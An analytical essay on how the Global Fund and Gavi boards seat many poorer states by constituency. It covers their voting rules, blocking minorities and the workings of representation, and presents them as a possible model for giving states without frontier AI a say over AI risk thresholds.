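# The constituency boards of the Global Fund and Gavi as a model for giving states without frontier AI a say over risk thresholds

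## The two funds, their boards and the question about AI

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, are organisations in Geneva that collect money, mostly from rich governments, and spend it on health in poorer countries. Gavi, founded in 2000, pays for vaccines, and the Global Fund, founded in 2002, pays for work against the three diseases in its name. Both are foundations under Swiss law rather than treaty bodies, and in each a board of 28 members, not all of whom vote, has the final say. Donor and recipient governments sit on both boards, along with charities, companies and, at the Global Fund, people from communities that live with the diseases.

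Many board members represent a constituency, a group of states or organisations that shares one seat and chooses who fills it. This gives about a hundred countries some representation on a board small enough to make decisions. Advanced AI raises a similar problem, because the companies that build the most capable systems are based in a handful of countries, while nearly all the others would bear some of the consequences if those systems did serious harm.

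### What the funds do, and with whose money

The Global Fund makes grants, and puts its spending at more than $4 billion a year in over 100 countries and $73 billion since 2002. It also reports supplying 28 per cent of all international financing for HIV programmes, 57 per cent for malaria and 80 per cent for tuberculosis. A country that receives a fund's money and runs the programmes it pays for is an implementing country, and a government, foundation or company that gives the money is a donor. Donor governments supply 94 per cent of the total, according to the Global Fund's *How We Raise Funds*. They pledge it in three-year rounds called replenishments. The latest round came to a final $12.64 billion, which the Global Fund (2026) announced in February, down from $15.7 billion in 2022.

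Gavi has a different job because vaccines have few sellers. Klabbers (2025) describes the routine in *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*. A country asks Gavi to pay for adding a vaccine to its immunisation programme, a committee of independent experts checks whether the country can manage it, and Gavi then covers the cost. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, buys the vaccines for nearly every country. Pooled orders give manufacturers a predictable market and Gavi some bargaining power. In 2013 an Indian company agreed to sell a five-in-one childhood vaccine at $1.19 a dose, compared with an average price of $2.17 a year earlier.

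Only poor countries qualify for Gavi's support. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* puts the ceiling at a national income of $1,820 per head. In 2025, 54 countries qualified, and their governments have to pay part of the vaccine bill. According to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive*, Gavi's board judged that the alliance beat most of its targets for 2020 to 2025 but fell short on an important one, reducing the number of "zero-dose" children, who get no routine vaccines.

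Gavi depends on fewer donors than the Global Fund does. By its own count, 77 per cent of its funding comes from direct contributions by governments, foundations and companies, and the rest comes from financial instruments, such as bonds that turn long-term pledges into immediate cash. Four donors (the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and the Gates Foundation) have together provided 65 per cent of its funding since it was founded, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. Gavi asked for $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. Donors pledged about $9 billion in June 2025, and a month later the board cut planned spending to $10 billion. According to Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026), the Central African Republic, Rwanda and Uganda now contribute money to Gavi as well as receiving it.

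The Global Fund's board adopts the strategy, approves grants and budgets, and hires and if necessary replaces the Executive Director. It also sets a "risk-tolerance framework", which covers risks to the fund's own finances, legal position and reputation. These powers come from the bylaws of the Global Fund (2022). In February 2026 the board used them to allocate $10.78 billion to countries for the next three years. In October it approved a new financing mechanism called the Malaria Impact Accelerator, as the Global Fund (2026) announced.

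Gavi's board has much the same powers, and the minutes of its December meeting (Gavi, 2025) show how it uses them. Members approved a formula that steers discretionary vaccine money towards countries with high child mortality and low income. They set a floor of $5 million and a cap of $120 million on what a country can get for its health system under another formula. They also cut about $200 million from the forecast for outbreak stockpiles and made Venezuela eligible for support. Much of this work involves using technical evidence to set cut-offs, with large consequences for the countries on either side.

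The secretariat, the permanent staff who run a fund and prepare the board's papers, drafts these lines rather than the members. The Global Fund's board has to meet only twice a year, while its secretariat works all year round, so members usually first see a question as the staff have framed it.

### Why the founders did not copy the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, gives each member state one vote in its assembly, whatever the state's size or contribution. If the two funds had adopted this rule, poorer countries would have held a comfortable majority in each.

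Gavi did otherwise mainly because of who took part in the discussions that led to it. Klabbers recounts that by the late 1990s childhood immunisation had stalled in the poorest countries, while children in rich countries were getting new vaccines that poorer governments could not afford. At a World Bank summit in March 1998, a representative of the drug industry asked why companies should invest hundreds of millions of dollars in an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying the existing vaccines for developing countries. The participants concluded that the best remedy for this market failure was to increase the use of new vaccines that poor countries could not afford or had given low priority.

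The money for that came from Bill and Melinda Gates, who wanted measurable results and did not want their gift to replace government funding. Their foundation signalled that it might give $750 million and called the other parties to a "proto board" in July 1999. By October a formal board was meeting. It included the WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates and Rockefeller foundations, donor governments, developing countries, research bodies and the pharmaceutical industry. The foundation signed the grant a month later. In an assembly of states, neither the vaccine makers nor the largest donor would have had a vote.

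Gavi had two boards in its first years. One was made up of representatives and set the direction. The other belonged to an American charity that held the funds, and its members sat as private individuals and made the funding decisions. The two boards merged in 2009. Gavi's board today has a block of unaffiliated members, who represent no organisation or country, and this block probably derives from the second board.

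The G8 governments took up AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in 2000, African heads of state and the UN General Assembly pressed for a fund in 2001, and the Global Fund opened in January 2002. By then AIDS activists had spent years demanding treatment, and they also wanted seats on the board. Gómez and Atun (2013), in *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*, compare the Global Fund and Gavi with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, which states created by themselves. They relay an argument, directly relevant to the WHO's rule, that people at risk of a disease should have their own representatives because a government may not know what they need or may have little incentive to find out.

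Gómez and Atun also argue that these mixed origins made the two funds more open and more accountable than the banks. This claim is less well supported, because they chose four agencies whose records they already knew, including some they had worked in, and then looked for the cause. They left out the WHO. Their paper is more useful for showing who pushed for seats on the boards than for proving what those seats achieved.

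Money must also have mattered, though that motive is harder to document. Donors contributed voluntarily and would presumably have given less to a fund where recipients could outvote them on every grant. Poorer states gave up the majority that the WHO's rule would have brought them, but they did rather well compared with their position at the World Bank, where votes follow shares of capital.

### Who sits on the two boards

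The Global Fund's board has 20 voting members, each with one vote. Eight seats belong to donor governments, and the Global Fund's *Members* page shows how they share them. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold one alone. Canada shares a seat with Switzerland and Australia, Japan with South Korea, and the European Commission with Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The eighth belongs to Point Seven, a group of northern European donors named after the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Sweden currently represents the group, and Denmark can stand in as the alternate.

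Seven seats belong to implementing countries, by region:

- Eastern and Southern Africa
- West and Central Africa
- Eastern Europe and Central Asia
- Eastern Mediterranean
- Latin America and the Caribbean
- South East Asia
- Western Pacific

The regional seats follow the WHO's six regions, with an extra seat for Africa. Latin America and the Caribbean therefore share one vote, while France has its own.

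All eight donor members are government or European Commission officials, while three of the seven regional members in late 2026 come from health ministries (those of South Africa, Nigeria and the Maldives). The other four are a hospital department head from Tunisia, a manager at a non-profit health organisation, an independent consultant and the health programme manager of a theatre company in the Pacific.

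Three more votes go to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and communities: one each for NGOs from developed countries, NGOs from developing countries, and people who live with HIV or come from communities living with tuberculosis or malaria. A private foundation and a company representative hold the last two of the twenty votes. The bylaws split the members into two voting groups of ten, and a contested motion has to pass in both. The foundation and the company are grouped with the donors, and the NGOs and communities are grouped with the implementing countries.

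Eight other members can speak but not vote. They are the chair, the vice-chair, the Executive Director, the WHO, the UN's AIDS programme (UNAIDS), the World Bank as trustee of the money, a seat for partner organisations such as the Stop TB Partnership, and a seat, held by Qatar, for public donors that have pledged at least $10 million but are outside the eight voting constituencies.

Gavi's board is a looser mixture, with 18 representative seats set out in its statutes (Gavi, 2018). Five are for implementing governments and five for donor governments. The WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have one each. The WHO and the World Bank can vote on Gavi's board but not on the Global Fund's. Vaccine makers have two seats, one for companies from industrialised countries and one for companies from developing countries. Civil society and research institutes have one each.

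Governments on Gavi's board also sit by constituency. Since January 2026, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, the European Commission and Norway have each led a donor group. The United States had a seat in 2025 but lost it after making no new pledge, according to Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding*. Among implementing countries, Gavi (2026) lists one constituency that combines the WHO's Americas and European regions, so countries from both regions share one vote.

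Nine unaffiliated members hold a third of the votes on Gavi's board. Gavi describes them as private individuals with no professional tie to its work, who bring an impartial view and skills in fields such as investment and auditing. The chief executive sits on the board without a vote. Gavi's chair, unlike the Global Fund's, comes from among the voting members.

| Members | Global Fund | Gavi |
|---|---|---|
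| Donor governments | 8 | 5 |
| Implementing-country governments or regions | 7 | 5 |
| NGOs and communities | 3 | 1 |
| Private foundations | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 1 | 2 |
| International agencies | no vote | 3 |
| Research institutes | none | 1 |
| Unaffiliated individuals | none | 9 |
| **Total votes** | **20** | **27** |
| Non-voting members | 8 | 1 |

Implementing countries thus have 35 per cent of the votes at the Global Fund and a little under 19 per cent at Gavi. In *Governance Committee Chair Report*, Abdi (2026) told the Gavi board in July that the implementing countries' caucus had asked for stronger representation, more leadership posts on committees and greater diversity among the unaffiliated members. The governance committee deferred the matter to an upcoming evaluation of the board.

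### The terms of the AI question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which a model may not be developed or released. It could be, for example, a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills thousands of people. Such probabilities are very hard to estimate for a new model, so capability thresholds serve as a measurable substitute. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt for any model that has it.

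A non-developing state is one where no frontier AI developer is based, whatever its income. Norway, which is among the richest countries in the world and leads a donor group at Gavi, is a non-developing state. So is Rwanda, which is a developing country. China calls itself a developing country but does not count as a non-developing state, because it has companies that build models close to the frontier.

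An epidemic engineered with an AI model's help would spread beyond the country where the model was trained. States without frontier AI are exposed to that risk, but the developers and the few governments with authority over them now mostly set the risk thresholds. The other states have good reason to want a say, but there are far too many of them for each to have a seat on a panel that could still function. The boards of the Global Fund and Gavi are one existing way to seat many weaker states beside a few strong ones. The question is whether such seats have let the weaker states change decisions that the strong ones cared about, and whether they could do so again when the decision is how much risk another state's companies may take.

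## Voting rules and what each side can block

Formal votes are a last resort on both boards. The Global Fund's bylaws require members to do their best to reach consensus, and any voting member may call for a vote only after that has failed. Under operating procedures that have since been amended (Global Fund, 2011), if the chair believed that members agreed, the chair restated the decision and declared consensus. If opinion was too evenly split, the chair could postpone the matter to the next meeting, ask for a show of hands that did not count as a vote, encourage amendments, or send a few interested members away to negotiate the wording.

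At some board meetings, members hardly vote. According to GFAN (2025), a network of groups that campaign for the Global Fund, the fund's board held only one vote in May 2025 apart from approving the agenda, on the terms of reference of the panel that reviews funding applications. The voting rules still matter at such meetings, because members who know they could defeat a motion can ask for changes before anyone votes on it.

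### Seven votes to carry a group, four to block it

When the Global Fund's board does vote, a motion needs a double majority, meaning two-thirds of the members present in each of the two voting groups. If all ten members of each group are present, a motion needs seven votes in each, so the blocking minority (the smallest number of votes that can stop a motion) is four in either group.

Extra support in one group cannot make up for a shortage in the other. A motion passes with fourteen votes split seven and seven, but fails with sixteen split ten and six. Because the bylaws refer to members present, attending and abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

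| Members voting together | Votes | Allies needed to block | Allies needed to carry their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Private foundation and company | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| France, Germany, United Kingdom and United States | 4 | none | 3 |
| All eight donor governments | 8 | none | none |
| Two African regions | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| NGOs and communities | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All seven implementing regions | 7 | none | none |

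The four donor governments that each have their own seat together have just enough votes to block a decision. The United States needs three allies from its own group to block one. The seven implementing regions can approve a decision on their group's behalf only if they all agree. If one dissents, the other six need a vote from the NGOs or communities. Blocking is much easier for the regions, since any four of them can do it.

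Four votes are a fifth of the board. Rivers (2014), in *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board*, reports that delegations had sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority if they did not get their way, which caused irritation. Rivers founded Aidspan, an independent monitor of the Global Fund, and had watched the fund's board meetings for a decade. He compared the fund with six similar organisations, including Gavi, and found that none had such a restrictive voting rule.

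He thought the double majority had led everyone to accept that rich donor governments must not push through whatever they wanted, and that the rule was no longer needed to protect this principle. He proposed a single two-thirds majority of all twenty members. Fourteen votes would pass a motion and seven would block it, so the ten donor members could override six implementer members if they won over the other four. The seven implementing regions could still block a motion by themselves, but only if all seven voted against it. The weak point in this argument is that donors may respect the principle because they cannot win without votes from implementers.

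The board has kept its double-majority rule. The Global Fund's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Board and Committees* summarises the changes up to 2022, none of which alters the rule. They concern matters such as terms of office, attendance and the choice of committee leaders. Abolishing the double majority would require amending the bylaws. The board does that by its ordinary procedure, so four members of the implementer group could presumably block it.

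One decision has a way round the blocking minority, probably because the fund cannot do without an Executive Director for long. The Global Fund (2026) confirmed the procedure in a paper on choosing the next one. Members score the finalists in secret ballots until one candidate is left, who then needs the usual double majority. If the candidate falls short, the threshold drops in steps that the board agreed in 2017:

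1. Fourteen of the twenty votes, with at least six from each group.
2. Any fourteen votes, whichever group they come from.
3. Any eleven votes.

Under this procedure, four opponents can delay an appointment but cannot prevent it if everyone else is in favour. A voting group can block the appointment if all ten of its members vote against it, because the ten remaining votes are not enough to approve it.

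The chair and vice-chair can also act for the board between meetings on matters they consider urgent, and if they disagree, the chair decides. The two posts alternate between the voting groups every three years. Under the 2011 procedures, the board could reverse such a decision, but this is much harder than blocking a motion at a meeting, since four votes can block a motion and a reversal would presumably need seven votes in each group.

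### What absences change

The Global Fund's board can make decisions only when it has a quorum, which is at least six of the ten members in each voting group, plus the chair or vice-chair. The required two-thirds is a share of those present, so the number of votes needed to pass or block a decision depends on attendance.

| Members of a group present | Votes that carry the group | Votes that block |
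|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

With only a quorum present, four votes in each group would pass a motion, so eight of the twenty members could in principle decide for the whole board. At that attendance, three members of either group could also block a motion.

Opponents of a motion have the most to lose by staying away. If six members of the implementer group favour a motion and four oppose it, the motion fails because six out of ten is less than two-thirds. If one of the four opponents misses the vote, six out of nine is exactly two-thirds and the group approves the motion. Blocking the motion by walking out is harder than voting it down, because five of the ten would have to leave to break the quorum, while four votes against are enough to defeat it. Each member may have an alternate who can vote instead, which should make accidental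 absences rare.

### When silence counts as consent

The Global Fund's board makes many of its decisions electronically between meetings. The *Annual Report on Status of Board Decisions* (2026) counts 45 decisions between the start of November 2024 and late January 2026, including the electronic approval of a $310.3 million operating budget for 2026.

Under the bylaws, the board can also take no-objection decisions, which pass unless a set number of members object by a deadline. For most motions, four members of the same voting group must object to block the decision. Members who do not reply count as having taken part, as long as the fund notified them properly, so the number of objectors needed stays at four even if hardly anyone responds.

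A motion to refuse funding, by contrast, stands unless four members of each group object. If the secretariat recommends refusing to fund a grant, the refusal stands even if all ten members of the implementer group and three members of the donor group object. If the secretariat recommends paying, four members of the donor group can stop the payment even if the other sixteen members support it.

The procedure thus makes it easier to withhold money than to spend it. The bylaws give no reason, but this is probably meant to stop grant recipients from overturning a negative assessment by themselves. Implementing countries lose the separate veto they would have at a meeting, where four of their members could vote down a motion to refuse funding. Even that would not release the money, because approving the grant would take a second motion, which four members of the donor group could block.

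In *Casting a Vote Against (Some) Electronic Voting*, Garmaise thought e-mail voting was fine for routine matters, such as giving countries more time to sign grant agreements, but unsuitable for controversial decisions, such as declining a request for "Phase 2" funding, the money for the later years of a grant. Members who object by e-mail have less chance to persuade others, and under the no-objection rule they may have to find allies in both groups before the deadline.

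Gavi allows much less to be approved through members' silence. Under its *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), members can approve only the annual accounts, minutes and most appointments this way, and a single objection stops the decision. Anything else the board decides without a meeting needs the written consent of every voting member. Gavi's *No-Objection Consent Decisions* (2024) lists eight decisions between the June and December meetings that year, including the appointment of an alternate board member. Gavi has renumbered the procedures since 2020, but it approved its 2024 accounts by the same route (Gavi, 2025).

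### Gavi's single count

Gavi's board has no voting groups. Under its statutes, members must also seek consensus first, and if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 27 votes are cast, 18 pass a motion and 10 block it. This rule appears in the 2018 statutes and is probably still in force. Gavi's *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) highlights changes to the articles on appointments and on the board's organisation and functions, but does not mention the article on voting.

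The five implementing governments need five more votes to reach the ten required to block a decision. With the civil society member, the vaccine maker from developing countries, the WHO and UNICEF on their side, they would still be one vote short. The five donor governments also need five allies, so neither group can block a decision alone, but the two together can.

The nine unaffiliated members are the largest group on the Gavi board, but they are one vote short of blocking a motion. If they all oppose one, it passes only if all eighteen representative members support it. A majority or a blocking minority will usually need some of the unaffiliated members. An implementing government that wants to stop a motion at Gavi has to persuade people who do not answer to any country, whereas at the Global Fund it can look for allies among other regions and the NGOs.

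Attendance also affects who can block a motion at Gavi. The quorum is fourteen, a majority of the voting members. If exactly fourteen vote, ten can carry a motion and five can block it. Only in that case could either set of five governments block alone. If 26 vote, a motion still needs eighteen votes to pass, but the blocking minority falls to nine, so the unaffiliated members could block by themselves.

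Gavi counts only members who vote, so abstentions have a different effect there than at the Global Fund. If the five implementing governments abstained, 22 votes would remain and 15 would be enough to pass the motion. The motion would then be easier to pass than if they had voted against it.

Amending Gavi's statutes requires the votes of two-thirds of all board members, so absences do not lower the threshold. The five implementing governments alone could not block an amendment that removed some of their seats, but the Swiss authority that supervises foundations would also have to approve it.

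### What one vote is worth

The American sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to compare voting rules in 1971, based on counting combinations of votes. He defined three measures:

- **The board's power to act** is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no that pass a motion.
- **A member's power to prevent** is the share of the passing combinations in which that member could defeat the motion by switching from yes to no.
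- **A member's power to initiate** is the share of the failing combinations in which that member could pass the motion by switching from no to yes.

A Global Fund motion needs at least seven yes votes from the ten members of each of the two voting groups. Ten members can vote yes or no in 1,024 ways, and 176 of these (17.2 per cent) reach that threshold: 120 with exactly seven in favour, 45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with all ten. Both groups reach it in (176/1,024)², or about 3.0 per cent, of their combined ways of voting. In 84 of a group's 176 ways (47.7 per cent), a given member is one of exactly seven in favour and could defeat a passing motion by switching to no.

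Gavi's 27 voting members can cast yes and no votes in about 134 million combinations. At least eighteen members vote yes in 8,192,524 of these, or 6.1 per cent. In 3,124,550 of those 8,192,524, or 38.1 per cent, exactly eighteen members vote yes and a given member is among them. The same method gives figures for the single two-thirds majority that Rivers proposed for the Global Fund.

| Measure | Global Fund | Global Fund under Rivers's proposal | Gavi |
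|---|---|---|---|
| Board's power to act | 3.0% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| One member's power to prevent | 47.7% | 44.9% | 38.1% |
| One member's power to initiate | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

A Global Fund member can therefore stop a motion more easily than a Gavi member can, but has more difficulty getting one passed. Rivers's proposal would nearly double the number of voting combinations that pass a motion, while only slightly reducing each member's power to prevent one. However, the individual figures don't show what implementing countries would lose as a group. Four of them together can now block any motion put to an ordinary vote, but four would not be enough under his proposal.

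These percentages treat every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. If the Global Fund's board voted that way, it would have to vote on about 1,500 motions to pass 45, the number of decisions it actually approved in under fifteen months. On real boards, staff and committees prepare motions that they expect to pass, and members revise them until most people can accept them.

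Members also have allies, and the assumption goes badly wrong when they vote together. If Gavi's five implementing governments vote as a bloc and the other 22 members toss coins, the five could defeat 98 per cent of the passing combinations by Coleman's measure, which makes them look almost as strong as if they had a veto. But they cannot stop a motion that 18 of the other 22 support. Members tossing coins would reach that level of agreement only about once in 460 motions, so this limit barely affects the measure. A board that works by consensus probably reaches it often, and the five governments would then lose.

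The count also leaves out anything that members can do outside the vote. A donor that loses a vote can give less next time, while a country that depends on a grant has no comparable threat. The percentages help compare voting rules, but they are a poor guide to who will win a particular argument.

### Stopping a decision and obtaining one

The double majority gives implementing countries much more power to block decisions than to obtain them. If the whole implementer group wants larger grants for the poorest countries, its ten votes still need seven from the donor group, so four donor group members can block the increase. Four members of the implementer group can likewise block a donor proposal to tighten the conditions on grants.

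How much a group gains by blocking a proposal depends on what happens if nothing passes. If four members of the implementer group vote down a stricter policy on which countries qualify for money, the existing policy stays in place, which is what they wanted. But if they vote down a budget because it is too small, the fund has no new budget until the board agrees on another, and the delay probably affects the countries that run programmes on its money first.

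A member who wants something new also has to get it onto the agenda, which the Global Fund's 2011 procedures made fairly laborious. A member had to submit a new motion in writing at least a full day ahead, the chair and vice-chair decided whether to admit it, and another member had to second it before any debate. Members had to take amendments to a committee's proposal to that committee's chair first. If the chair rejected an amendment, they could raise it at the meeting only with significant support from other members. When a committee recommended how to divide funding among proposals, the board ordinarily had to vote on the whole package rather than on parts of it.

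Gavi is more open in this respect. Any member may ask the board to take up a matter that is not on the agenda, and any four members can require a meeting. Gavi's five implementing governments can therefore make the board discuss an issue, but they cannot block its decisions.

Under Gavi's statutes, board decisions do not bind the organisations represented on the board. A majority can change how Gavi spends its money, but it cannot make a donor government pledge more. Donors to both funds set their own pledges, and implementing countries have no vote on them.

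Members can sometimes use a veto to win concessions. If donors want a new policy and need seven votes from the implementer group, four of its members can withhold their votes until the donors change the text or support another motion. This works only if the donors want the policy enough to make the concession, and if the four can go without the policy longer than the donors can.

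## One seat for many countries: choosing, instructing and supporting a representative

Four votes from the implementer group can block a motion at the Global Fund, but each of those votes may be cast on behalf of twenty or more governments. Those governments have to agree on who will represent them and what that person should say. The United States has its own seat, so it only has to settle its position at home.

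### How a constituency picks its member

The Global Fund (2016) bylaws, since amended several times, leave the choice of board member almost entirely to the constituencies. Each constituency designs its own selection process, within any minimum standards the board sets, and its member normally serves for two years. The Global Fund's older operating procedures also called for broad consultation within the constituency.

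*The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024) found no two constituencies with the same internal practices. They nominated and rotated members differently, and some had much more detailed written rules than others. The consultancy Morrow Sodali surveyed 128 people on and around the board and interviewed 49 for the assessment.

The two African constituencies, Eastern and Southern Africa and West and Central Africa, cover 46 countries and do much of their work jointly. The African Constituency Bureau, their shared office in Addis Ababa, supports the two board members and traces its origin to a governance framework that the constituencies wrote in 2012. Muniu and Hakizinka report that, at a three-day meeting in Johannesburg, both constituencies changed how they select board representatives. They now elect a member and an alternate for each seat. The bureau's *Induction of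 ESA and WCA Global Fund Board Members* describes the 2024 elections, whose winners took over after the board's April meeting.

Gavi's board has more control over who joins it than the Global Fund's does. Under Gavi's 2020 procedures, its governance committee puts forward whomever a constituency selects, unless the person lacks the minimum qualifications or the constituency broke its own selection rules. If implementing countries in the same group dispute a seat, they first try to settle it themselves. If they fail, the committee recommends a solution to the board, so the donors and vaccine makers on the board could help decide who speaks for a group of poorer states. A constituency can replace its member at any time, which gives it leverage over a representative who ignores its wishes. The Global Fund's bylaws do not state this right, though a constituency's own rules may.

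A donor constituency such as that of Canada, Switzerland and Australia has a much easier job. On the Global Fund's list of early December 2026, the constituency's board member is a director general at Canada's foreign ministry, and the alternate is the head of the health section at the Swiss development agency. Only Australia holds neither post, whereas in an African constituency of twenty countries, eighteen hold neither.

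### From thirty documents to one position

Preparation for a Global Fund board meeting starts six to eight weeks ahead, when the board's three committees meet. According to GFAN, delegations then receive the papers gradually, usually 20 to 30 documents and presentations. Delegations consult their constituencies and one another. In the last few days before the meeting, they circulate short position statements, which show who agrees with whom while there is still time to change a motion's wording.

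Each constituency has a focal point, a person who coordinates information within it. The focal point for Canada, Switzerland and Australia keeps three aid ministries in touch. The focal point for West and Central Africa has to get technical papers to more than twenty health ministries, many of which do not work in English, and collect their answers in time.

The African constituencies also settle general priorities at larger meetings. APHRC's *With One Voice* describes a meeting in Addis Ababa where more than 100 people from 46 countries discussed what they wanted from the Global Fund's strategy. The constituencies hold annual consultations too. Participants can agree at these meetings that Africa wants more money for health systems, but they cannot instruct a member on an amendment that another delegation proposes the night before a vote, so the member has wide discretion on questions like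 that.

Few of the countries that share a seat have someone at the meeting to advise their representative. A delegation normally has at most ten people. According to the Global Fund's participant list for the April 2024 meeting, the Eastern and Southern African delegation included people from the health ministries of Malawi, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. Five people, including the board member and the focal point, came from the African Constituency Bureau.

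Many members deal with their uncertain mandate by reading out prepared statements. Morrow Sodali saw this as a way for members to ensure they had represented their constituencies properly, but thought it spoiled board discussion. The more open exchanges had moved to retreats and other informal settings. Gavi's board heard the same complaint in a 2016 self-evaluation. Gavi's *Review of Committee Charters* (2017) replied that discouraging statements could take power away from some constituencies. This concern has some merit, because an agreed text lets twenty governments check afterwards that their member said what they had asked for, and it protects a member who is less fluent in English. But the text is of little use once the argument moves on, and a member who sticks to it will probably have little effect on the compromise.

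### Two years in the seat

A member of the Global Fund's board who serves a full two-year term may attend only about four regular meetings. David Kihumuro Apuuli of Uganda said in interviews for the African Constituency Bureau's *Looking back looking forward* that he had first been an alternate and then the full member for Eastern and Southern Africa for only about a year. He wanted the constituencies to change their rules so that anyone they elected would serve the full two years.

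Board members serve two-year terms, while the Executive Director serves a four-year term and works on the fund's business every day. Many of the people who spoke to the consultancy Morrow Sodali thought that the two-year terms made the board lose its institutional memory, and the consultancy listed the difference in tenure among the reasons for distrust between board and staff.

The African constituencies partly make up for short terms by moving people between posts, and serving as alternate is reasonably good preparation for the board seat. Susan Mochache, then a senior official in Kenya's health ministry, became alternate for Eastern and Southern Africa in 2020. By April 2024 she was the board member, and she has since run the Bureau. John Jingu of Tanzania attended that month's meeting as a delegate and later became the alternate.

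Rotation also shares the seat among countries. Since 2016, Uganda, Ethiopia, South Africa and Kenya have all supplied the member for Eastern and Southern Africa. But a small country may still wait a long time. If twenty countries took strict two-year turns, each would hold the seat once every forty years.

A government official who serves a full term as a representative may leave government before the term ends. Gerald Gwinji was the top civil servant in Zimbabwe's health ministry when he began a second term as alternate in 2018. When he and the member, Kebede Worku of Ethiopia, handed over in 2020, the African Constituency Bureau's *The African constituency renews its instances* described both as former officials.

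### Ministers, professors and a theatre company

Officials hold all the posts in both African constituencies at present, but this is unusual among the seven regions. The Global Fund's list of early December 2026 gives these people:

| Region | Member | Alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern and Southern Africa | Deputy health minister, South Africa | Permanent secretary for health, Tanzania |
| West and Central Africa | Health minister, Nigeria | Health minister, Central African Republic |
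| South East Asia | Permanent secretary for health, Maldives | Professor of microbiology, Nepal |
| Eastern Mediterranean | Head of a hospital department, Tunisia | Professor of epidemiology, Iran |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | Manager at a health NGO | Associate professor at a medical university, Bulgaria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Independent consultant | Independent consultant |
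| Western Pacific | Health programme manager of a theatre company | Vice-chair of Malaysia's coordinating committee |

The coordinating committee in the last row is a national body of officials, NGOs and others that writes a country's requests for Global Fund money and oversees how the country spends it. The Tunisian member has chaired his country's committee since 2014, and the alternates from Iran and Nepal have also worked on their countries' committees. People with this experience know how grants run in practice, but they do not necessarily take instructions from a government.

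It is questionable whether a seat still represents states when a consultant fills it. A consultant cannot commit a finance ministry to spend more on its country's HIV programme, and ministers cannot order a consultant to change a vote. The donor representatives are all officials who can call their capitals during a break. Several people told Morrow Sodali that board members should hold more senior positions in the relevant institutions.

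Some of these people, though, have been involved with the Global Fund for much longer than any minister is likely to be. Dereck Springer, the alternate for Latin America and the Caribbean, has also been the region's board member and focal point, and he chaired the whole implementer group from 2013 to 2015. The region's current member was previously its alternate and sits on the committee that oversees strategy. Unlike most new ministers with a health system to run, someone with that background can spot a change buried in a long paper and knows whom to approach about it.

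Ministers who hold regional seats also don't always speak for their regions. Lambin, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism*, interviewed eight current or former senior officials of three global health funds. One from Gavi said of health ministers who held regional seats on its board that "they often only talked about their own country". The official blamed a lack of money for the consultation that real representation requires. This is one person's impression, and the paper is not always reliable about the boards (it gives the Global Fund five seats for recipient countries, when it has seven). But the claim is plausible, because a health minister answers to a government at home, which has no particular reason to care whether the minister spoke for a neighbouring country.

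Constituencies therefore choose between a minister, who may represent one state strongly and the rest weakly, and a professional, who may represent all of them but with little authority. The professional seems good enough for supervising grants and programmes, and may well be better. A minister's backing must be worth more when the board needs governments to make commitments, or when a vote could set a member against a major donor. The African constituencies come closest to having both, since their members hold office and have a permanent staff to do the reading.

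### Two duties and one vote

Under Article 7.2 of the Global Fund's bylaws, board members serve as representatives of their constituencies and, "subject to their respective representative roles", must act in good faith in the fund's best interests. The words "subject to" appear to put the duty to the constituency first. Morrow Sodali put the duty to the fund first, saying that members should bring their constituencies' views into the discussion but owe their final duty of care to the Global Fund.

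People around the board doubted whether members act for the Global Fund as a whole rather than for particular constituencies. When Morrow Sodali asked them to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), this one scored 0.07, the lowest of all. The highest score, 1.31, went to the statement that the respondent's own constituency contributed effectively to board meetings.

The two duties usually call for the same decisions, because a well-run fund is good for the countries it supports, but they can conflict when money is short. According to the African Constituency Bureau, the African constituencies accepted at the July 2026 board meeting that the Global Fund had to make hard choices and become more efficient, but said that the board should judge any reform mainly by its effect on countries. That position satisfies both duties only until someone has to choose which programme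 to cut.

Disagreement within a constituency is more awkward. For example, at the same meeting the board approved a mechanism that lets countries buy health products through the Global Fund's procurement system with their own or third parties' money. African countries do not all need this. Some have good purchasing systems and want to keep using them, while others are short of cash and would benefit from the fund's offer to pay suppliers in advance. The two African constituencies supported the mechanism as a voluntary addition, so each country could decide whether to use it.

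This was a sensible answer to an easy question. The Bureau's account mentions no open dispute, though an office that serves both constituencies would have little reason to publicise one. Many board decisions cannot be voluntary. When a board adopts a formula that moves money towards countries with high child mortality, as Gavi's did, some countries in a region gain and others lose, but their shared member cannot split the vote. If eleven of twenty governments favour a motion and nine oppose it, the board counts one full vote in favour and none against from that constituency.

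When countries do agree, a shared seat can combine their influence. In July 2021, both African constituencies voted against the framework for the Global Fund's next strategy after raising the same concerns for 18 months, as they explained in Aidspan's *Why the African Constituencies Voted No for the Global Fund Strategy Framework*.

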